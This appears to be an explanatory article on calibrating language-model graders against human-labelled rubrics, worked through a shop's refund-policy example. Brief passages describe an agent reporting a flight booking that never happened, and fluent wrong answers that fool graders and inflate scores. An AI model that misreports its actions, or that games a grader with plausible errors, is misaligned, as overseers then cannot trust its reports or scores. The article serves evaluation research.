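# Calibrating model-based graders against human-labelled rubrics

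## Graders, rubrics and calibration

A model-based grader (or grader) is a language model that scores or classifies the output of another AI system. Researchers also call it an LLM (large language model) judge, autograder or autorater. Developers use graders to compare models, to supply the reward signal when training a model, and to curate synthetic training data, according to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). In each case the grader replaces a person who would otherwise have read the output, so its verdicts are useful to the extent that they match the ones that person would have given. Calibration means measuring how closely they match and acting on the result. It requires a rubric, which is a written set of criteria describing what earns each verdict, and a sample of outputs that people have labelled using that rubric.

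### Code, people and models

Suppose an online shop wants to know how often its support assistant's replies state the refund policy correctly. The shop could write a program to check the replies, pay people to read them, or have a language model assess them. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls these code-based, human and model-based graders.

A code-based grader applies a fixed rule, such as searching the reply for a phrase, running a test on software, or checking a database to see whether a refund went through. Such checks are fast and cheap, they return the same result every time, and an engineer can quickly find out why one failed. They give wrong results when a correct answer takes a form their author did not foresee. If the policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, a search for "30 days" fails a reply that correctly gives the customer a last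 date of 14 June, and passes one that wrongly counts the 30 days from the order. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, partly because the grading code was looking for "96.124991…" and penalised "96.12". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the grading and other faults in the tasks and ran the model in a less restrictive software set-up, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from fixing the number-matching rule.

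People can follow the meaning of a reply, check its facts and notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, but they are slow and expensive. In 2012 more than 655,000 people took the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and wrote over 1.3 million essays, according to Zhang's *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (2013), an overview from the American testing organisation ETS. Zhang also notes that some human raters score harshly and others leniently, some let one good feature influence their score for the whole essay, and their standards drift over time. Human reviewers also made mistakes in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), which studied live business agents. Working alone, they reached 67.9% accuracy in deciding whether one agent had completed its task, compared with 75.6% for a grader alone and 82.1% for the two together.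 The study gives no confidence intervals, so the order could be partly luck, but the result is still a reason to treat human labelling as skilled work that needs its own checks. People's verdicts remain the reference because the shop wants to know what a careful person applying the rubric would decide.

A model-based grader reads free text as a person does, copes with phrasings that no programmer listed, and is cheap enough to read everything. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reports that its best grader took less than a thousandth of the time and money that non-expert human graders did. In a small pilot, it matched or beat their accuracy in several cases. However, a model-based grader costs more to run than code, and it can return different verdicts on the same reply between runs. Its mistakes are also harder to find than those of a string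 search, since no line of code explains them. Anthropic therefore advises using code where it is sufficient, models where the task needs them or extra flexibility helps, and people mainly for validation. The methods combine well. For a support assistant, code can confirm that the refund exists in the database while a model assesses whether the reply explained it properly.

Much of what language models now produce is hard to check with code. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed AI agents based on interviews and a survey, contrasts coding agents, whose work can be checked by compiling it and running tests, with agents used in insurance, whose errors appear only later as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference answer, so a correct reply scores lower if it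 uses different words. Evaluators who cannot write a rule to check outputs, and cannot afford to have people read them all, have to use a model as the grader.

### What a grader receives and returns

The simplest verdict is pass or fail, and the refund question needs nothing more. A score on a scale, say from 1 to 5, records degree but gives the grader and the human labeller more ways to differ. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used *Autorubric*, their software framework for grading with rubrics, to run Gemini-3-Flash over 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The model matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one pass-or-fail criterion, factual accuracy. On four criteria with scales, it matched the exact level only 38 to 58% of the time, but came within one step 85 to 93% of the time. A single pass-or-fail criterion is not enough to show that such criteria are more reliable in general,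 and exact agreement is harder to reach when there are more levels to choose from. The framework also allows unordered categories, such as "too short" or "too long", and lets the grader abstain when the output does not contain enough information for a verdict.

A grader can also choose the better of two outputs, or declare a tie. This suits a developer who must pick between two versions of an assistant, and it reveals small differences that a scale would not. However, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared. A preference also doesn't show whether either output is acceptable, since the better of two refund replies may still misstate the policy.

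A grader's accuracy depends on what its prompt contains. Dev and colleagues' basic prompt contains an instruction, a scoring scale with a description of every level, the question, and the response to grade. For refund replies, it also needs the policy text, since otherwise the grader can only compare a reply with what shops usually promise. A reference answer can also help a lot. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a grader on ten mathematics questions, presenting each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When they first had GPT-4 solve each problem independently and then added its solution to the grading prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems, but the wrong answers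 in the prompt had misled it.

For agents that act over many steps, the grader may receive the whole transcript, including the agent's calls to other software, or the final state of the system the agent worked on. The two can conflict. For example, an agent may output a message that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A grader that receives only the closing message cannot catch this. *Agent-as-a-Judge* covers a newer kind of grader that runs checks and gathers its own evidence before giving a verdict.

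### What calibration means

Calibrating a grader means checking its verdicts against human labels, then using the result to adjust either the grader or the score its developers report. The calibration set consists of the outputs that have both a human label and a grader verdict. For example, the shop might draw 200 of its assistant's replies at random. People use the rubric to mark each reply as a pass or a fail, and the grader does the same.

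| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 152 | 20 | 172 |
| **Grader fails** | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The two most useful figures come from reading down the columns. Of the 160 replies that people passed, the grader also passed 152. This share, 152/160 or 0.95, is its sensitivity. Of the 40 replies that people failed, the grader also failed 20, and this share, 20/40 or 0.50, is its specificity. The grader recognises a correct statement of the policy nearly every time, and it lets through half of the incorrect ones. (The names depend on treating a pass as the positive result. An analyst who set out to detect wrong replies, and counted a fail as positive, would swap them.)

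The grader passed 172 of the 200 replies, a raw pass rate of 86%, while people passed 160, or 80%. By coincidence, the grader and the people also agreed on 172 replies, the 152 that both passed and the 20 that both failed, so their raw agreement is 86% as well. Neither figure shows how low the grader's specificity is. The grader also passed 86% of a further 1,000 replies that no person has read. The shop can assess the quality of those replies only by using what it learned about the grader from the 200.

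In machine learning, calibration more often has another meaning. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right, so about 70% of predictions made with 70% confidence should be correct. A grader can be well calibrated in this sense and still grade poorly. If the refund grader attached a confidence of 86% to every verdict, its confidence would exactly match its accuracy on these 200 replies, but it would still pass half of the wrong ones.

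Rewriting the grader's prompt until the scores look right is not calibration either. Suppose the shop expects about 80% of replies to pass, and makes the prompt stricter until the grader passes 160 of the 200. The new prompt may have reached that total by failing 12 more correct replies while still passing the same 20 wrong ones. The pass rate would then match the human one, but the grader would be wrong about 40 replies instead of 28, and only the human labels could reveal this. For physical instruments, the JCGM's international vocabulary also distinguishes adjustment from calibration. Under its entry *adjustment of a measuring system*, an instrument usually needs to be calibrated again after it is adjusted.

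Some authors use "calibration" loosely to mean a kind of adjustment. Rao and Callison-Burch use "few-shot calibration" to mean placing labelled examples in the grader's prompt. Five such examples raised the grader's accuracy on students' chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%. Rao and Callison-Burch could measure that gain because teachers had already graded the 819 decisions on which they tested the grader.

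### From essay scoring to language models

Testing organisations faced this problem decades before language models were used for grading. In 1966 Ellis Page reported an automated essay rater that was indistinguishable from human raters, according to Attali and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (2006). ETS has used its e-rater program since 1999, at one time as the second rater alongside a person on the GMAT business-school test. Developers of such systems typically took a few hundred essays that people had already scored, looked for measurable features of the text that predicted the scores, and combined them in a statistical model. The human raters trained on a rubric, were certified, and were continuously monitored. Researchers then compared how often machine and human agreed with how often two humans did, and usually found similar rates. Attali and Burstein thought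 this test too weak, because a program that uses only an essay's length agrees with people almost as well as people agree with each other. An early version of e-rater gave its top score to a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times. Human raters gave the same essay the lowest possible score, Zhang reports. Testing programmes set rules for when a machine score may count and when another human rater is needed.

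Language models became common graders after June 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots. They cited earlier trials of model grading, including their own, and added a systematic comparison with people. Six models answered the questions, and 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers they preferred. GPT-4 judged the same pairs in both orders, and a win counted only if it held in both. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, and with GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The often-quoted 85% therefore measures GPT-4's agreement with people on chatbot answers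 in 2023, and only on pairs where both had a clear favourite.

Newer models have reached higher agreement with humans on other tasks. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark on research integrity, GPT-5.5 and three human annotators applied the same rubric, and the model matched the annotators' majority verdict on 90.8% of 997 responses. Because that task asks for a label under a written rubric, while MT-Bench asked for a preference, the difference between 85% and 90.8% doesn't measure progress.

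By 2026 model-based graders were in common use. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used a model-based grader. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. They used language models to read the papers and checked 110 by hand; model and human agreed 95% of the time on whether a paper used a grader. Companies report similar habits. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 31 teams with deployed agents answered the question about evaluation; 52% used model-based graders and 74% used human checks. In *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which makes agent software, the figures were 53.3% and 59.8%.

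Checking graders against human judgments has spread more slowly. Only 16% of the 2025 papers in the survey by Yang and colleagues reported such a check, and across all years 254 of the 679 papers that used a grader reported one. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) covers a narrower field, methods for estimating how uncertain a language model is. Of its 67 papers, 61 used an automatic method to decide which answers were correct, and 14 of those 61 compared the method's verdicts with human ones.

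## What is wrong with a score that has no rubric and no human check

Suppose the shop had written no rubric and labelled no replies. It asks a language model whether each reply handles refunds well and reports that 86% pass. Without a rubric that defines "well", nobody can show that a verdict is wrong. The shop also has no human labels to compare with the grader's verdicts, so it doesn't know how often the grader passes bad replies or fails good ones. Until it knows those error rates, a raw pass rate of 86% is consistent with almost any true pass rate, meaning the share of replies that people applying a rubric would pass.

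### Without a rubric, no verdict can be wrong

Suppose a reply gives the 30-day limit correctly but leaves out that the shop does not refund sale items. One reader passes it because everything in it is true, while another fails it because it would mislead a customer who bought a sale item. If the grader passes the reply, neither reader can show that it made a mistake, since "handles refunds well" fits both readings. A rubric could settle this by requiring a reply to mention every exclusion that applies to the customer's order. Anyone could then check the verdict against the policy. Anthropic's guide proposes a similar test for evaluation tasks, which is that two experts working independently should reach the same pass or fail verdict, and warns that vague rubrics make a grader's verdicts inconsistent.

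Naming a quality, such as helpfulness or coherence, is not enough either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) criticises researchers for validating graders by their correlation with human judgement when there is little agreement on what human judgement is or how to collect it. Definitions of the same criterion differ between benchmarks and sometimes within one. In Yang and colleagues' set of 70 hand-annotated papers, graders' scores for overall quality correlated fairly well with people's, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower. A grader that does well on overall quality may therefore do badly on the criterion a developer cares about.

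When a standard exists, people can find out why a score changed, as they did when Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%. In this benchmark, an agent reruns the code behind a published paper and answers questions about the results, so most questions have a known answer. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* attributes most of the rise to a different scaffold, the software through which the model runs code and reads files, and not to grading. The change of scaffold took the score from 42% to 78%.

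The remaining 17 points came from correcting the grading and the tasks. The developers had originally run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had zero width, so the checking program failed answers over tiny decimal differences. Some questions were also unclear, and answers based on a valid reading were marked wrong. The developers marked eight tasks as correct by hand and removed a ninth, which needed a dataset that was no longer online.

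This case shows that a carefully built benchmark can understate a score by 17 points until someone reads the failed answers. It doesn't show how often language models misgrade, because the faulty grader was an ordinary program. The developers say these faults were much less apparent when the best agents scored about 20%. Their leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually validated figure only for the top entry, so some of the other 48 scores may still be too low.

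### Without labels, the error rates are unknown

A rubric would tell the shop what each verdict should be, but not how often the grader gets it right. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as graders of feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The feedback was itself written by models, and human experts had labelled the comments from six of them. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a grader that accepted everything would have been right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, at 53.5%, but also accepted the fewest valid ones, at 83.8%. Newer models may do better, but the refund grader's specificity of 0.50 is not an unusually pessimistic example.

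The shop cannot safely use error rates from someone else's evaluation either, because a grader's error rates depend on which model wrote the outputs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to problems with known solutions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' wrong solutions often contained visible faults such as self-contradictions, while strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

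*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which compares machine-written situation reports with professionals' reports, found a similar drop in graders' agreement with human labels. It measures agreement by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa fell from 0.76 on the professionals' reports to 0.47 on the machine-written ones, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 0.86 to 0.73. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because there were only 50 items of each kind.

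Even if a model grades better than people, the shop needs human labels to get evidence that it does. Some developers would argue that the strongest models now grade better than people, so human labels would only add mistakes. This may well be true for criteria with checkable answers. For example, a model may check whether a reply gives the number of days stated in the policy more reliably than an inattentive reviewer. But the shop can check the reviewer's labels against the policy too. When the grader and the reviewer disagree, a second person can read the policy and see which of them was right. If it is usually the grader, the shop has good evidence that the grader is better than its reviewers.

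Stronger graders still make avoidable errors, such as changing a verdict when two answers swap places, which doesn't affect the quality of either answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight graders on LLMBar, a benchmark on which they choose between two answers. The more accurate graders changed their verdicts less often after a swap, but MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger models, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

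Other criteria have no answer key, such as whether a reply to an angry customer is tactful or whether medical advice suits a patient. The standard there is expert judgement, so it is unclear what grading "better than the experts" would mean. It is more useful to compare how well the grader agrees with experts with how well the experts agree with one another. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two are about equal on complex medical reasoning. On the benchmark HealthBench, agreement scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between model and physician, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. On MedHELM, which used a different statistic, agreement was 0.47 between a group of models and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. On these tasks a grader might reasonably stand in for one more physician. Researchers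 can say this because HealthBench involved 262 physicians and MedHELM 49 clinicians.

### One raw pass rate fits many true ones

The replies that a grader passes are of two kinds: correct replies that it recognises and incorrect replies that it lets through. The share of all replies that are correct and pass is the true pass rate times the sensitivity. The share that are incorrect and pass is the rest of the replies times the grader's rate of letting errors through, which is 1 minus the specificity. Adding the two gives the raw pass rate:

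raw pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the shop's calibration set, the 152 correct replies that passed make up 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 of all replies, and the 20 incorrect replies that passed make up 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The overall pass rate is therefore 0.86. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive this equation for model-based graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and connect it to a 1978 method for correcting estimates from imperfect diagnostic tests.

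The equation has one known quantity, the raw pass rate, and three unknown ones. Very different assistants can therefore produce the same score:

| True pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct and passed | Incorrect and passed | Raw pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 76% | 10% | 86% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 53% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 53% | 33% | 86% |

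One reply in 20 misstates the policy in the second row, and almost half do in the third, yet the two assistants have the same score. The shop might leave the former running but would surely switch off the latter. Even a true pass rate of zero could produce this score, if the grader passed 86% of incorrect replies. If the shop knew that the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both at least 0.90, the true pass rate could still be anywhere from about 84% to 96%.

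Human labels let the shop estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and then solve the equation for the true pass rate. Grading more replies without human labels does not help, because even a million verdicts would give a very precise raw pass rate but leave the other three quantities as uncertain as before.

The true pass rate can also be higher than 86%, so the assumption that graders are lenient does not make 86% a ceiling. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect grader overstates low true pass rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true pass rate equals (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]. For the refund grader, this is 0.50 / 0.55, or about 91%. Below that point its raw pass rate is too high, and above it too low. For the grader in the second row of the table, the errors cancel out at 50%, which is why it understates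 a true 95% as 86%.

### Rankings and trends

A developer choosing between two assistants may not care about the true pass rate, as long as the better assistant gets the higher score. This works if the grader has the same error rates on both. The equation can be rearranged as

raw pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true pass rate

where J, known as Youden's J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For fixed error rates this is a straight line with slope J. If J is above zero, a higher true pass rate always gives a higher expected score.

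Raw scores can rank two assistants in the wrong order when the grader's error rates differ between them. Suppose the shop's current assistant, A, has a true pass rate of 80% and a raw pass rate of 86%. Assistant B is right only 75% of the time, but it writes fluently and its errors are more convincing. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of only 0.30 on B's replies, so B's raw pass rate is 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.70, or 90%. A shop that chose by raw score would pick B and send out five more wrong replies in every hundred.

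These figures are invented, but the difference in specificity is smaller than the one Zhou and colleagues measured between Llama's and Qwen's solutions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared J directly on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, J on biology questions was 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. A correction that assumed equal error rates could put the wrong model ahead. On mathematics the two values were 0.64 and 0.67, a difference that could be due to chance. The assumption behind a raw ranking is therefore sometimes reasonable, but finding out when requires human labels on both systems' outputs.

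The slope shrinks every measured change, even when the same grader scores one assistant on the same task over time. The refund grader's J is 0.95 + 0.50 − 1, or 0.45, so a true improvement of 10 points, from 80% to 90%, appears as a rise of 4.5 points, from 86% to 90.5%. With 1,000 replies graded before the change and 1,000 after, sampling error alone can easily produce a difference of up to about 3 points, so a true gain of 5 points, which would appear as 2.25, would be hard to distinguish from noise.

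A score can also rise when nothing has improved. Suppose a new version of the assistant still gets 20% of its replies wrong, but phrases them so plausibly that the grader's specificity falls from 0.50 to 0.30. The raw pass rate rises from 86% to 90%, nearly as much as it would if the share of correct replies had risen by 10 points.

### A rubric, labels, both or neither

A developer may lack only the rubric or only the human labels. These gaps limit what the developer can claim in different ways, and one is easier to fix than the other.

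| The shop has | What it can claim | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| A rubric, no labels | The grader passed 86% of replies when given this rubric. | People can label a sample of the replies already graded. The old verdicts remain usable. |
| Labels, no rubric | The grader agreed with these particular people on 86% of replies. | The shop can write a rubric, but people must then label the replies again. |
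| Both | About 80% of replies meet this rubric as these people apply it, within a margin of error. | The shop can trace each disagreement to the rubric, the grader or the labeller. |
| Neither | This model, given this prompt, passed 86% of replies. | If the shop kept the replies, it can write a rubric and start again. |

A rubric that nobody has checked against human reading may leave out what matters most. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. Its grader's rubric had three criteria: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice, and personalisation. People who read the transcripts found 30 recurring faults, and half of them fell outside the rubric, such as losing track of the cart or not waiting for the customer to confirm an order. The grader often detected these problems. In 220 conversations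 it wrote 114 notes describing a confirmation or cart fault, and in 113 of those cases it marked the conversation down for brand voice.

None of the 220 conversations failed the company's automatic quality gate, but the rubric was only partly to blame, because the company had connected the gate to crashes and a few fixed checks, not to the rubric scores. This is one company's account of one product, but people found the missing criteria only when they read the conversations.

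When human labels lack a shared standard, the result of checking a grader against them also depends on whom the developer asked. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one grader's scores on 1,600 news summaries with the ratings of three experts and five crowdworkers, who had each rated the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The grader's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four.

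The crowdworkers and experts received the same instructions, so this is a milder case than having no rubric. The experts had also seen one another's scores before their second round of rating, and Narayanan does not identify why the two groups disagreed. Still, a developer with only the crowdworkers' labels would have discarded the grader, while one with only the experts' labels might have kept it. Writing a rubric afterwards cannot recover what either group had in mind, so people would have to label the summaries again.

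*SciIntBench* had both a rubric and human labels. It sampled 200 responses for each of five ways of framing a request, to compare agreement across the five. Agreement was lowest on covertly framed requests, both between people and graders and among the people themselves, which suggests that those cases are hard to judge under the rubric for people as well as graders.

Without a rubric or labels, individual verdicts can still be of some use. Someone at the shop could read the 14% of replies that the grader failed and soon see which were wrong. That would uncover some real errors, but the shop still wouldn't know how many remain among the 86% that passed.

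Many researchers could check their grader against human judgments with little extra work. Yang and colleagues found 433 papers that used both a model-based grader and human evaluation, but 179 of them did not report how the two compared. In about three-quarters of those 179, people and the grader had assessed at least one of the same criteria, so the researchers could probably have made the comparison with data they already had. Others would first have to find labellers. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 involved no human experts.

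## Writing a rubric that can be checked

The hardest part of writing a rubric is describing what earns each verdict. Listing criteria such as "accuracy, tone, completeness" is quick, but to describe a pass and a fail on each one, the author must decide in advance how to grade replies that are partly right.

### The main choices

A grader using a holistic rubric considers all the criteria together and gives one verdict on the whole output, while a grader using an analytic rubric gives a separate verdict on each criterion. The shop could ask for a single pass or fail on whether a reply states the refund policy correctly, or for separate verdicts on details such as the time limit and the exclusions. A single score cannot show what went wrong, which is one reason evaluators have moved towards separate criteria, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).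 With separate verdicts, the shop's engineers can see what to fix, but the shop then needs a rule for combining them.

A general rubric applies to every output of a given type, while a task-specific one lists what a good answer to one question must contain. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses task-specific rubrics to grade AI agents that search the web and write long reports. Experts wrote 20 to 43 criteria for each of its 101 prompts, and the benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work. A shop can get much of the same precision from a general rubric by giving the grader the customer's order record along with each reply. The criterion "gives the correct last date" then stays the same for every customer, although the date differs.

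Verdicts can be binary or graded. Sharma and colleagues' graders could mark a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The researchers measured agreement with people by macro F1, which averages a grader's accuracy over the possible verdicts so that a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with three verdicts, and 0.72 to 0.76 when they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". *DRBench Pro* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, also found higher agreement with binary verdicts for all three of its graders, on 3,695 verdicts. Some of this gain is automatic, since fewer levels leave less room to disagree. A middle level is still worth having if somebody would act differently on it. The shop would not, because it has to correct a half-wrong refund reply just as it would a wrong one.

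An analytic rubric also needs a way to turn several verdicts into one score. Anthropic lists weighted scoring, a rule that everything must pass, and a hybrid of the two. Sharma and colleagues used weights from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults such as false statements, and calculated

score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

where the verdict is 1 for satisfied, 0.5 for partially satisfied and 0 otherwise. They treat criteria with weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, as mandatory, and point out that an overall score of 60% may mean either a dangerous gap in the essentials or a sound answer that lacks polish. Weights suit long tasks where partial success has some value. Anthropic's example is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which is better than one that fails at once. They suit the refund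 question badly. With four equally weighted criteria, a reply that gives the wrong deadline and gets everything else right would score 75%, and the customer would still miss the deadline.

Requiring a reply to pass every criterion avoids this, but it compounds the grader's errors. Suppose that on each of four criteria the grader passes 95% of the replies that deserve to pass, and that its errors are independent across criteria. It then passes only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the replies that deserve to pass all four. The loss is smaller if the errors fall on the same replies. The shop therefore has to calibrate the combined verdict as well as the separate ones.

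Finally, the designer has to decide whether to supply a reference, such as a model answer or the policy text, and how the grader should use it. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked graders whether a reference supported an answer fully, partly or not at all, and counted an answer that left something out as partly supported. On one set of questions, Zhang made incomplete answers by keeping only about half of the reference's content. GPT-4.1 identified 16% of these when it listed the claims in the answer and checked each against the reference, and 87% when it listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer covered them. The second method had an advantage because Zhang had defined an incomplete answer as one that omits content from the reference. On another set, where the wrong answers repeated common misconceptions,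 checking the answer's claims worked about as well as checking its coverage of the reference. A refund rubric needs one criterion that checks whether the reply covers the policy, to catch omissions, and another that checks the reply's claims against the policy, to catch false statements.

### The two-expert test

Anthropic's test for an evaluation task is whether two experts working separately would reach the same verdict. The same test applies to each criterion in a rubric. The shop can give a draft criterion and a dozen replies, including some that are hard to judge, to two people who know the refund policy and have them grade separately. When they disagree, each points to the words in the reply and the criterion that decided their verdict. Usually they have read the same phrase differently, and the rubric's author can then choose between the two readings.

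The Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* recommends that experts write the rubric before they label anything, and treats their disagreements as a sign of where the rubric is vague. In its example, one designer takes "playful" to mean creative language and another takes it to mean bright colours. Two designers could also easily disagree on one of the guide's own sample criteria for a colour palette, whether the colours "work together to create the right atmosphere".

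A criterion can pass the test and still be a poor one. Everyone would give the same verdict on "The reply contains the word 'refund'", but that verdict wouldn't show whether the reply is correct. Experts may also agree because they share a habit that the rubric leaves out. Two long-serving support staff might both pass "you have about a month" because they know the shop is relaxed about late returns, while a grader that has only the text fails it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three graders with people on seven sets of outputs, which mostly used graded scales. On six of the seven, every grader gave lower scores on average than the people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated conventions among the human raters could be the cause. So it helps if at least one of the two experts comes from outside the team that wrote the rubric.

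### From "Was the reply helpful?" to observable criteria

"Was the reply helpful?" fails the two-expert test because one reader can pass a friendly reply that answers the question, while another fails the same reply because its date is wrong.

The shop should first decide what the score should measure. Helpfulness covers tone, speed, whether the refund went through, and whether the information was right. Anthropic's sketch of an evaluation for a frustrated customer seeking a refund has separate checks for whether the refund went through, whether the agent showed empathy, and whether it based its answer on the policy it had looked up. The shop in this example cares only about whether the information is right, so its question becomes "Does the reply state the refund policy correctly?"

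Readers can still disagree about what "the refund policy" includes, so the shop next gives every labeller and the grader the same policy text, along with the customer's message and order records. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and excludes sale items.

"Correctly" then has to become something that a reader can point to. A criterion is observable if a reader can settle it by quoting words from the reply, or by noting that certain words are missing, and comparing them with the policy and the records. This produces three criteria:

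| Criterion | Pass | Fail | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time limit** | Gives the limit as 30 days from delivery, or gives the correct last date. | Gives a different limit, counts from another day, or gives no limit. | Gives a last date, but the records contain no delivery date. |
| **Exclusions** | Mentions every exclusion that applies to the order, or none applies. | Leaves out an exclusion that applies. | The records do not show whether the item was on sale. |
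| **Other statements** | Everything else in the reply about refunds agrees with the policy text. | At least one statement contradicts the policy or adds a promise or condition that is not in it. | The part of the policy that covers the statement is missing from the material supplied. |

Some replies will still be borderline under these descriptions, and a worked example can settle those better than more adjectives. For the time limit, the shop could add: "'You have about a month from when it arrives' fails, because a customer who relied on it in a 31-day month could be a day late." The reason helps people and the grader decide similar cases, such as "by the end of next month".

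The shop must also make sure its assistant's instructions match the rubric. The time-limit criterion fails a reply that mentions no limit, which is only fair if the shop has told the assistant to give one. Anthropic describes a similar mismatch at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In several tasks, METR told models to reach a certain score, but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

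The "unknown" verdict is for missing evidence. Anthropic recommends giving a grader this option, because a grader that must choose between pass and fail may invent the facts it lacks. The verdict needs a narrow definition, or the grader may use it for anything difficult. A reply that omits the time limit should fail, because the omission is the fault. A reply that gives a last date should be marked "unknown" if the delivery date hasn't been supplied. Human labellers need the same option, or their verdicts will not be comparable with the grader's.

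How the shop counts unknown verdicts affects its score. Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software can leave a criterion with an unknown verdict out of the score, give it zero or partial credit, or treat it as a fail. Suppose 860 of the shop's 1,000 replies without human labels had passed, 100 had failed and 40 were unknown. The raw pass rate would be 86% if the shop counted the unknowns as fails and 89.6% if it left them out. The shop should report the number of unknowns along with the rate. If there are many, the grader's input is probably incomplete.

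A reply fails overall if it fails any criterion and passes if it passes all of them. If it fails none but at least one is unknown, the overall verdict is unknown. Before using the rubric, the shop can write a reply that should pass every criterion and check that it does. Anthropic recommends such a reference solution because it shows that the task is possible and that the graders work. The shop can also write one bad reply for each criterion, with only that fault, to check that the grader can fail it for the right reason.

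### A correct policy applied to the wrong purchase

Suppose a customer bought a jacket and a lamp at full price. The jacket arrived on 2 May and the lamp on 15 May. The customer asks how long there is to return the jacket, and the assistant replies, "We give refunds within 30 days of delivery. Your order arrived on 15 May, so you have until 14 June." The policy and the arithmetic are correct, but the assistant used the lamp's delivery date. The last day to return the jacket is 1 June, so a customer who trusts the reply could return it 13 days late.

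Two experts could easily disagree when applying the three criteria. One passes the reply on the time limit because it states the limit as 30 days from delivery, which is all that the description requires. The other fails it because 14 June is not the correct last date for the jacket. Under the first expert's reading, the reply passes overall, because no exclusion applies and nothing else in the reply contradicts the policy text, which doesn't mention this customer's deliveries.

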